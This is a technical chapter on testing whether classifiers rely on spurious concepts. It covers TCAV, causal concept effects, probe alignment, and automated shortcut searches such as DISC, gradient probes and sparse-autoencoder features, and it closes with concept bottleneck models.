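A TCAV analysis produces two numbers, the accuracy of the linear classifier in step 3 and the score in step 6. People often read either of them as proof that the network relies on the concept. It helps to keep three properties apart:

- A concept is *decodable* if a classifier can read it from the activations.
- The output is *sensitive* to the concept's vector if a small step along the vector changes the class score.
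- The concept has a *causal effect* on the output if changing the concept in the input, and nothing else, changes the output.

Decodability is the weakest of these. The network that identified a clinical centre from a knee X-ray showed that the image contained that information. Similarly, a classifier trained on a hidden layer shows that the information reached that layer, but later layers may discard it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, adds that a flexible enough classifier can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations don't contain the concept.

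Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. They found a mismatch, in both directions, between what can be decoded from its activations and what affects its answer. The network keeps one list of activations for each patch of the image, plus a summary list from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear classifiers to decode the total count from these lists. They also copied a list from one image's run into another's to test whether the answer changed accordingly.

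In the final layers, the classifier could decode the total from a single patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the classifier did much worse on such patches, yet replacing one patch's activations could switch the answer from 1 to 2. The classifier could decode the total from the summary list from the middle layers onwards, but the list affected the answer only in the last few layers. These results come from one network and simple synthetic images, with 20 pairs of images for the copying experiment, but they are enough to show that a network may ignore information that a classifier decodes accurately and use information that it decodes poorly.

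In language models too, the features a classifier uses to detect a concept can differ from those the model uses to answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a linear classifier that uses the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. The study splits the activations into many small features and removes some of them. Removing features important to both the classifier and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features important only to the classifier flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The top-ranked features for the classifier and for the model overlapped by only about 12%.

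Sensitivity is a closer measure of whether a network uses a concept, and Schnoor and colleagues treat it as the answer to that question. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change in the network's activations, possibly towards activations that no real image would produce. It can also miss a concept whose influence does not lie along a single direction. Most importantly, it measures the influence of the vector used to represent the concept, and that vector may also represent other things.

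### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed measuring the effect of the concept itself. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0), an image I and a classifier's output f(I), the *causal concept effect* is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

E means the average, and do(C = 1) means setting the concept to "present" in every image while changing nothing else. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to show the concept with images that don't, which would mix the effect of the concept with the effect of whatever accompanies it.

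An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 1,000 photographs have the same skew as the Waterbirds training set, and two models assign each of them a score between 0 and 1 for "waterbird". The average scores are:

| Bird and background | Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
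| Landbird on land | 475 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For Model A, the average score of the 500 images on water is (475 × 0.98 + 25 × 0.40) / 500 = 0.951. The average on land is (25 × 0.60 + 475 × 0.02) / 500 = 0.049. The raw difference is therefore 0.90.

With the same bird in the image, changing the background from land to water raises the score from 0.60 to 0.98 for a waterbird and from 0.02 to 0.40 for a landbird. Both increases are 0.38, which is the causal concept effect. The other 0.52 of the raw difference comes from the difference in birds, because 95% of the images on water show a waterbird and only 5% of those on land do.

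Model B does not use the background, so its causal concept effect is zero, but its raw difference is still 0.932 − 0.068 = 0.86. Anyone who compared only the raw differences, 0.90 and 0.86, would conclude that the two models rely on water almost equally.

A model can rely on the background even when its worst-group accuracy is high. If every image got exactly its group's average score and the cut-off were 0.5, Model A would classify all 1,000 images correctly, so its worst-group accuracy would be 100%. The background would still move every score by 0.38, so a waterbird on land that was slightly harder to recognise could easily fall below the cut-off.

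An effect of zero is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because the effect is an average. If a water background raised the score by 0.3 for small birds and lowered it by 0.3 for large ones, and the two were equally common, the effect would be zero even though the background changed every image's score. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this cancellation, and Goyal and colleagues do something similar when there are more than two classes.

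### Estimating the effect with edited or generated images

In the example, holding the bird fixed only required comparing groups already in the data. This is valid if waterbirds on land look just like waterbirds on water apart from the background, as they should when researchers paste the birds onto backgrounds at random. In real photographs, ducks stand on land but not on water, so the comparison would include the effect of visible legs. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could record all such differences in natural images, so they change the image instead.

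The most reliable test is to control how the images are made. One can paste the same bird onto a lake and onto a field, run both images through the network, and average the difference in scores over many birds. Where this is impossible, Goyal and colleagues train a variational autoencoder to generate the images. One part compresses an image into a short code, and another draws an image from a code, a class label and a value for the concept. They use it to draw pairs of new images from the same random code and label, with the concept switched on in one and off in the other. They also use it to compress a real image and redraw it with the concept switched, then compare the network's outputs for the original and redrawn images.

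They tested both on tasks where they could compute the true effect by editing the images directly. In one task, the network classifies a bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is that the bar is red. In the other, it classifies a room as a bathroom or a shower, and the concept is an unrelated object pasted into the scene.

| Task | Images with the concept, by class | True effect | Generated pairs | Redrawn images | Raw difference | TCAV score |
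|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The network in the first row ignores colour, so its raw difference of 0.21 reflects only the skew of the data and almost exactly matches the gap between 60% and 40%. The generated pairs come within 0.05 of the true effect in every row. The redrawn images are much less reliable. In the third row they give an effect of 0.04 when the true effect is 0.39, so an analyst who had only that estimate would wrongly conclude that the network does not rely on colour.

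The last column is on a different scale, so 0.76 can't be read as an overestimate of 0.00. A TCAV score is the share of inputs with positive sensitivity to the concept, and its neutral value is 0.5. The table also omits the comparison with random vectors that Kim and colleagues require. Even so, the scores barely differ between networks whose true effects range from 0.33 to 0.69.

Goyal and colleagues had to use two classes that are hard to tell apart, bathrooms and showers. With more distinct classes, the networks learned to ignore the pasted object, however often it appeared with one class. On coloured digits, a large network relied more on colour than a small one. How strongly a correlation affects a network therefore depends on the task and the network as well as the data.

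A generator learns from data that may have the same correlation as the network's training data, so it may add a waterbird whenever it draws water. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking the estimates by treating the class itself as the concept, which should produce a large effect, and by adding a dummy concept at random, which should produce none. On coloured digits, the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and the dummy had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but passing both doesn't show that they are right. Some concepts also can't be changed alone. For example, a photograph can't be changed to show night while keeping its bright sunlight.

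The true effect was unknown for photographs of celebrities, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with those obtained by changing hair colour with StarGAN, a separate image-editing network. The two methods gave similar estimates of the effect of blonde hair on a classifier of men and women. This agreement provides some reassurance, but both image editors are imperfect and could share an error.

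Image-editing tools have improved a great deal since 2019, and researchers now apply the same idea to medical images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) covers a case in which the X-ray view correlates with effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Changing only the view in an image shows whether a network relies on it, even when the test set has the same skew as the training set. Without such edits, one would need an unbiased test set, which a hospital may not have. The paper acknowledges that real data probably violate an assumption behind most methods of this kind, but argues that the edited images can still be useful.

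Text is easier to edit than an image. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether a text classifier exploits a feature by removing the feature from texts that contain it and measuring how the classifier's probability for the suspected label changes. It counts the feature as exploited only if the probability drops on average by more than a set amount and a paired t-test finds the drop significant. The minimum drop is needed because a consistent but negligible influence can pass a significance test.

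(In a network with a causal graph built in, one can also intervene on the concepts directly and doesn't need an editor.)

### When the vector stands for something else

In another experiment with the bars, 90% of the horizontal ones were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class produced this misleading score.

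An invented example shows how a concept can get a high TCAV score without affecting the network's output. A hidden layer has two activations. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for water and −1 for land. The class score is the first activation, so the background does not affect it. The concept images come from data in which 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds and 95% of those on land are landbirds. The average activations are therefore (0.9, 1) for the images with water and (−0.9, −1) for the others. Subtracting the second average from the first, a common way to get a concept vector, gives (1.8, 2), or (0.67, 0.74) after scaling to length one. The derivative of the class score along this vector is 0.67 for every image, so the TCAV score for "water" is 1, although water has no effect on the class score.

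Comparison with random vectors would not catch this, because the vector has a real and consistent influence on the class score. That influence comes from the birds, since the vector doesn't represent water alone. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, mention a similar case from earlier work, in which a vector for "blue" may be entangled with the concept "sky".

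Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, investigated how common such misaligned vectors are. (A *probe* is a classifier trained on a network's activations, as in step 3.) They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 148 concepts for visible objects, such as "car", "horse" and "building". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without the object until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing the object. Finally, they trained a second probe, using these 50 images as its examples of the concept. None of its training images contained the object, so a second "horse" probe might learn from pictures of empty pastures.

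On test images where guessing would be right half the time, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy. The deliberately misaligned ones averaged 74%, keeping about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. An accuracy of 74% or even 81% is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents its concept. Perfect accuracy on the training images is even weaker evidence, because a hidden layer has far more activations than there are training images. The ordinary probes separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts.

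Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that the two vectors for a concept pointed in similar directions. The vectors' average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44. The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

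That conclusion is probably broadly right, but the experiment may overstate it. The second probe's "positive" images were chosen because they lay on the concept's side of the first probe's boundary, which by itself makes the two probes' vectors somewhat similar. Some of the misclassified images may also share real features with the object. Trucks have wheels and shiny metal, for example, so a "car" probe that learned those features from trucks would have learned something about cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define spurious features broadly, as any that predict the object without being causally necessary for it.

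Their other evidence does not depend on this procedure. The images they generated to match the ordinary "car" vector contained roads and vegetation. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph.

### Measuring alignment instead of accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to replace plain accuracy. *Hard accuracy* is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they have replaced with random ones that don't contain the concept. For the *segmentation score*, they split the probe's output into a contribution from each location in the image and calculate what share of the positive contributions lies inside the object's outline. *Augmentation robustness* measures how much the probe's output changes when they mirror the image, remove its colour, or alter it in another way that should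 leave the concept intact.

They compared several ways of making a vector, including the difference between average activations and a "segmentation" vector trained to match the object's outline. They also tried versions that use the same weights at every position in the image.

| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Ordinary probe, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 |
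| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
| Segmentation, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |

The two segmentation vectors have the lowest accuracy but the highest hard accuracy, while the other three keep their order. Choosing a vector by its accuracy would therefore mean picking the ordinary probe with the same weights everywhere and passing over the two that are most accurate when the background changes. Even the best hard accuracy is only about 11 points above guessing. Either none of these vectors represents its concept well, or an image of a horse pasted onto a random scene is so unusual that the network's activations no longer resemble those for any normal horse. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

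The segmentation score also depends on the size of the object. A vector whose contributions were spread evenly over the image would score the fraction of the image that the object covers, so 0.16 could be good for small objects and poor for large ones. The comparison between vectors is still fair, because they were all scored on the same images.

Augmentation robustness is the least informative of the three on its own. Write Δz for the change in activations when one alters the image. The measure is

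1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖,

where ‖Δz‖ is the length of the change. It equals 1 if the change is perpendicular to the vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly any two directions are close to perpendicular. With 10,000 activations, a vector chosen at random would score about 0.99 and represent nothing. The ordinary probe scores 0.99 for mirroring and 0.94 for a new background, so the second figure does suggest that it responds to backgrounds, but a high value would not have cleared it.

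Misaligned vectors can still contain much of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found scores of about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes, whichever kind of vector they used. But in several late layers, the scores had no clear peak for dogs. Analysts often choose a late layer because probes are most accurate there, so they could pick one where the vector is poorly aligned.

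The choice of concept images matters at least as much as the choice of layer. In the calculation with two activations, a concept set with equal numbers of both birds on each background would give the vector (0, 1), and the derivative of the class score would correctly be zero. Taking 25 images from each of the four groups in the 1,000 invented photographs would give 50 with water and 50 without, and the bird would no longer predict the background. With so few images, the vector would still be noisy, and other features could separate the two sets by chance.

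Rare counterexamples help trained classifiers more than methods based on averages. If 99 of 100 concept images share a spurious feature, the one exception hardly moves an average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. Consistent with this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that ordinary probes became more accurate with more images, but the difference of averages did not.

If a hospital has scanned the same knees on both machines, it doesn't need a vector. It can directly estimate the scanner's effect for patients like those by averaging the difference between the network's grades for the two scans of each knee. A vector is more useful for a concept that is hard to edit, such as a patient's age in an X-ray. In that case, the hospital should match its concept images for severity of disease before it trusts the score.

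## Searching for a shortcut that nobody has named

A concept vector tests one concept, and somebody has to think of that concept first. An engineer who has never noticed the hospital tags in a set of X-rays will test the network for bone spurs, joint space and whatever else a radiologist looks at. The scores for those concepts can look normal even if the network depends heavily on the tags.

Suppose a network's score for severe arthritis is z₁ + w·z₂, where z₁ is an activation for bone spurs and z₂ is one for the hospital tag. A clean vector for bone spurs is (1, 0), and the derivative along it is 1 for any w. The TCAV score for bone spurs is therefore 1 whether the network gives the tag no weight (w = 0) or ten times the weight of the spurs (w = 10). If the vector also pointed partly along z₂, the tag could affect the bone spur score, but nobody would recognise the effect as a sign of a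 tag.

### Explanations tested on hidden shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with planted shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. The networks were trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. To check whether a network had learned a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

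They then tried three types of explanation: heatmaps, TCAV, and rankings of the training images by their influence on the network's error on a given test image. When the tester knew what to look for, heatmaps and TCAV both detected the tag and the stripes. Neither reliably detected the blur, even when the tester looked for it. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag in networks that didn't use it, but TCAV did not.

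When the tester did not know the signal, TCAV failed, as expected from the arithmetic. Its scores for clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. The influence rankings showed tagged training images only if the tester happened to choose a tagged test image.

The evidence on heatmaps is less clear. On images without the tag, three of the four heatmap methods produced different maps for the two kinds of network, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on Adebayo and colleagues' scale. But an engineer usually has no normal network for comparison, and a difference between two maps of an untagged image doesn't show that a tag was the cause.

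Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people who saw any of the explanations gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3, and people who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV results rejected it, with a median of 2.

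These results are about methods in which a person chooses the concepts or the images. The conclusion was already contested in 2022, when *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* proposed another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown and argued in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective. The more important change since 2022 is that algorithms now propose the candidates. An early method of this type cuts images into segments and clusters them. Adebayo and colleagues expected it to find a tag but not a blur. The experiments on the newer searches below don't include a blur, so these searches may have the same weakness.

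### Scoring a large bank of concepts

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, replaced the engineer's short list with a bank of 224 concepts. A text-to-image model drew 200 pictures of each concept, and a linear classifier turned them into a concept vector, as in TCAV. Their method, DISC, assumes that a spurious concept's link with the label varies across the data. A bed helps to identify cats in indoor photographs but not in outdoor ones, whereas the shape of a cat helps in both. DISC looks for this variation as follows:

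1. Train a network in the ordinary way, and cluster the images of each class by the network's activations and predictions.
2. Combine one cluster from each class, at random, into an "environment", until every cluster belongs to one.
3. For each environment j, compute the gradient M_j of the average loss with respect to the weights of the final layer. This matrix has a row for each class and describes how training on that environment alone would change the weights.
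4. Multiply M_j by the concept vector v. The result measures how strongly the environment ties the concept to each class.
5. Take the class y with the largest total across environments, and compute the variance of its values:

S = Var_j [(v · M_jᵀ)_y].

Suppose the values of "bed" for the class "cat" in four environments are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Their variance is 0.125. If the values for "whiskers" are 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, their variance is 0.0025, so "bed" ranks higher.

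A high variance shows that a concept is unstable, but not necessarily that it is spurious, since a genuine sign that appears in only some patients could also have a high variance. The measure also misses a shortcut that never varies. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat in the training data lies on a bed, nothing in the data can separate the cat from the bed. The same problem arose in the linear example, where the scanner and the bone spur were identical columns.

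In MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, the three highest-ranked concepts for cats were "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain". For landbirds in Waterbirds, they were "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot". Wu and colleagues then removed some of the correct concepts from the bank. Without "bed" and "sofa", the top three for cats became "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley". Without "bamboo" and "forest", the top three for landbirds became "canopy", "ground" and "plant". The method evidently finds concepts closely related to a missing one, though the test is easy when the bank still contains "bedrooms".

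Shortcuts were harder to identify in images of skin lesions. Known shortcuts in these images include rulers, ink and gel bubbles, but the concept bank had no entry for rulers. The top concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". Wu and colleagues, who already knew about the rulers, matched "stripes" to the rulers' markings. An auditor who saw only the word "stripes" would have to look through the images to find out what it referred to.

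DISC uses its ranking during training. It blends pictures of the high-ranking concepts into images of the other classes, so that dogs also appear with beds, and recomputes the ranking at every pass through the data. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Test bed | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 32.3% | 30.8% | 36.1% |

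MetaShift provides the best evidence here. On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which on its own reached 76.2%. This weighting requires knowing the background of each training image, so the Waterbirds result doesn't show what a search without such labels can do. On FMoW, standard data augmentation reached 35.7%, almost as high as DISC. For skin lesions, Wu and colleagues measured how well the network ranked malignant lesions above benign ones, where 50% is chance. DISC raised this score by a large margin, from 36.4% to 55.1%, but that is still close to chance.

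### Decomposing the activations and probing the mistakes

A concept bank contains only concepts that its builders thought of and that an image generator can draw. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its candidate shortcuts from the network's activations. The method needs a trained network and held-out images with ordinary labels, and it involves no retraining.

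For each class, they collect the images that the network assigns to it, cut them into patches and record each patch's activations in the last hidden layer, where no activation is negative. They put these in a matrix A, with a row for each patch, and approximate it as

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W.

Each column of W is a direction in the space of activations, and U records how much of each direction every patch contains. Because these amounts can't be negative, directions can't cancel one another, so they tend to correspond to visible parts of the image, such as feathers or waves. A person can learn what a direction represents by looking at the patches that contain the most of it.

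Vitry and colleagues use the network's mistakes to rank the directions. When the network misses a waterbird, the image still shows a waterbird's body, so it probably lacks a water background. When the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, that body is absent, so a water background probably caused the mistake. Correcting the first mistake should therefore add the concept of water to the activations, and correcting the second should remove it.

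Let a be the activations for a misclassified image and L the loss for its true label. One large gradient step towards the right answer gives

a′ = a − d∇L,

where d is the size of the step. (The network's weights stay the same.) Let I_k(a) be 1 if direction k is present in a, and 0 if it is not. The score of direction k for a class is

S_k = ½ (E_FN + E_FP),

where E_FN is the average of I_k(a′) − I_k(a) over the members of the class that the network missed, and E_FP is the average of I_k(a) − I_k(a′) over the images it wrongly put in the class.

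Suppose a "waves" direction is present in 20% of the missed waterbirds before the step and in 90% after it, so E_FN = 0.7. Among landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, its frequency falls from 90% to 30%, so E_FP = 0.6 and the score is 0.65. If a "webbed feet" direction goes from 80% to 90% in the first group and from 30% to 20% in the second, its score is only 0.1. Vitry and colleagues flag any direction that scores above 0.55. They chose this threshold by comparing scores with the known shortcuts in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, so the method's results on those two datasets benefited from knowing the shortcuts in advance.

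The reasoning can fail when the genuine evidence is hidden. If the network missed some waterbirds because reeds covered their feet, correcting those mistakes might also add the concept "webbed feet".

On Waterbirds, the patches for the flagged directions were mostly background, usually dense vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. About half of the training runs also produced a direction for autumn leaves, whose patches occasionally included a camouflaged wing.

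Vitry and colleagues then subtracted the flagged directions from the activations of each test image, and compared the result with subtracting the same number of random directions. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the planted shortcut is gender. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Test bed | Unchanged network | Flagged directions removed | Random directions removed |
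|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is the clearest, although 63.8% is far below the 91.4% that group DRO reaches with background labels and a larger network. On CelebA, the results of random removals varied too much (±17.9 points) for the comparison to be very informative. On coloured digits, removing the flagged directions lowered accuracy on the worst group. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape share directions there, so removing one damages the other. Finding a real shortcut therefore doesn't guarantee a safe way to remove it.

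The CelebA directions correlated only weakly with gender. Their patches showed hair, lips, eyebrows and make-up, presumably because gender is spread over the whole face. The patches for one direction flagged for "blond" showed long blond hair. Vitry and colleagues think this direction may represent length more than colour, but if it mainly represents colour, the method flagged the feature the network is supposed to use.

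They conclude that the method doesn't invent a bias where the network has none, but in networks trained on randomly coloured digits, it flagged an average of 1.4 directions with one held-out set and 2.1 with another. Removing these directions lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% and 75.5%, respectively. No direction in these networks scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have avoided the false alarms but might have missed real shortcuts.

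### Describing what the network listened to

Both of these searches require access to the network's hidden layers, but Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, need only its output. They silence short pieces of a recording to see which ones change the prediction, and keep the most important tenth. Six audio-language models, which describe sounds in words, then caption these pieces. For each class and captioning model, a language model condenses the captions from 30 recordings into five concepts. A concept counts only if it comes from the captions of at least three of the six models.

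They tested this on five pairs of sounds, each a target and a companion that occur together in real recordings. For each pair, they trained one network on recordings of the target with the companion and another on recordings of the target without it. To check whether the first network had learned the shortcut, they measured how much its recall (averaged over the target and all other sounds) fell when the companion was absent from the test recordings.

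| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

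The first four networks had learned the shortcut, and the search identified three of the four companions. It described the fourth, the wind, only as a "continuous sound", which would help an auditor who listened to the recordings. The dog network had not learned to use the clock, and the search correctly did not report it. A test for correlations in the data alone would have flagged all five pairs.

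Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms on the clean networks, which had no planted shortcut. None of the planted companions appeared in the concepts for those networks, but the clean applause network did produce "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Most of its explained recordings contained crowds, and half contained music, which can sound like a beep when it is cut short. They regard "explosion" as a captioning error, and the other two as evidence that the search can discover shortcuts they had not planted. They didn't test whether the network used either sound, so these two concepts could be false alarms or signs that the "clean" network had a shortcut after all.

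### Sparse features in language models

In language models, researchers often get their candidates from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a hidden activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each direction vᵢ is a *feature*, fᵢ(x) is the amount of that feature in x, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. The features don't have to be named in advance, but someone has to interpret them after training.

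In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to repair a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether a person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so DISC would have had no variation to work with.

SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues, uses human judgement instead of variation. It first estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero. A person then looks at the text that activates the influential features and decides which features are irrelevant to the task, without needing to know beforehand that gender is the problem. SHIFT then switches those features off.

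On biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, this raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% with some retraining. The share of predictions that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% is chance. The model, Pythia-70M, is very small by current standards, and gender is an easy shortcut to recognise. A shortcut such as a quirk in how one website formats its biographies might look harmless or make no sense to the person judging it.

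A shortcut can also go undetected in the leftover term ε(x), because nobody can judge a feature that the dictionary doesn't contain. This term made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations, and deleting it from the model's main pathway severely disrupted the model, so it contains information the model needs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) analysed a biography classifier of the same kind with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, and still found leftover terms that affected the output.

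A later method, CircuitLasso, makes the search faster. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to repeat the biography experiment on three language models. It gets profession accuracy comparable to SHIFT's with fewer features and much less computing time, especially on the larger models. According to a summary in *AudioSAE* (2026), one group found that sparse features had no advantage over ordinary linear classifiers in several tasks. This is a serious objection to using sparse features for a concept one can already name, but it matters less for a search, because an ordinary classifier needs labeled examples of the concept. *Position* (2025) recommends in its full title using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns.

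*UNMASK* searches the text instead of the activations. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns as small executable rules, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never". The method keeps the rules that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, then applies the removal test described earlier to find which ones the classifier uses. In classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the test confirmed that BERT, a widely used language model, used nine of ten candidate patterns, while RoBERTa, a later variant, used only six. Both had learned from the same data, so nobody could have predicted from the correlations alone which shortcuts each one used.

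### When the search finds nothing

*UNMASK* searched for shortcuts in sentiment classification and found correlated patterns, but none that the classifier used. Rebalancing the data on those patterns didn't help, which supports the finding. The result covers only patterns that someone can write as a short rule about the text, which would exclude sarcasm or a reviewer's general style.

The candidates, the data and the threshold limit every empty result in this way. Gradient probes also need data with enough mistakes, because the ranking uses only those. Even with enough mistakes, the method can miss a planted correlation. In one version of the coloured digits, the nines were usually grey, but the method flagged no direction for that class in any of the ten runs. Vitry and colleagues think the network treated grey as a default and barely encoded it.

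When a search finds no shortcut, the chance that the network still has one depends on how often the search misses them. Suppose that 100 of 200 networks have a shortcut, and that a search finds 75% of them and never raises a false alarm. It finds nothing in the 100 networks without a shortcut and in 25 of those with one, so 25 of the 125 networks with an empty result still have a shortcut. An empty result therefore lowers the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 20%, which is still too high to assume that a network has none.

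The 75% figure comes from the audio search, which identified three of four shortcuts. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. If the true rate were 19%, the search would miss 81 of the 100 shortcuts, and 45% of the networks with an empty result would still have a shortcut.

An auditor can better estimate how reliably the search finds shortcuts by planting some in copies of the training data, retraining the network on each copy and counting how many the search finds. The auditor can then report that the search found no shortcuts in the real network but found, for example, 18 of the 20 planted in the copies. The planted shortcuts should be as varied as possible, because a search that finds every hospital tag may still miss a blur.

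## Reading, removing and retraining concepts in a bottleneck model

To test an ordinary network for a shortcut, an auditor first has to work out how its hidden layers represent a concept. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), each concept has its own score, so the auditor can see which concepts the head uses, delete any that domain knowledge rules out, and retrain the rest of the model. This assumes that a score called "bone spur" measures bone spurs, which depends partly on how the model learned that score.

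### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the encoder g and the head f. For training example i, let xᵢ be the image, cᵢⱼ the recorded value of concept j, and yᵢ the label. L_C measures the error in predicting a concept, and L_Y measures the error in predicting the label.

- *Independent*: the encoder minimises Σᵢⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ). The head learns separately from the recorded concepts, by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ), and receives the encoder's scores only once the model is in use.
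- *Sequential*: the encoder learns in the same way, but the head then learns from the encoder's scores, by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).
- *Joint*: both parts learn together, by minimising Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

The number λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the joint form becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, it approaches the sequential form. Suppose mixing traces of the mobile scanner into the bone spur score would lower the label error by 0.05 and raise the concept error by 0.2. With λ = 1, the weighted total error rises by 0.15, so training discourages the mixing. With λ = 0.01, the total falls by 0.048, so training favors it.

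The three forms therefore differ in what the head's weights mean. In the independent form, the weights describe how the recorded concepts relate to the label. They will look sensible even if the encoder detects bone spurs partly from the scanner, because the head was not trained on the encoder's scores. In the sequential form, the head can give a score extra weight because of the scanner traces in it. In the joint form, the label error also changes the scores.

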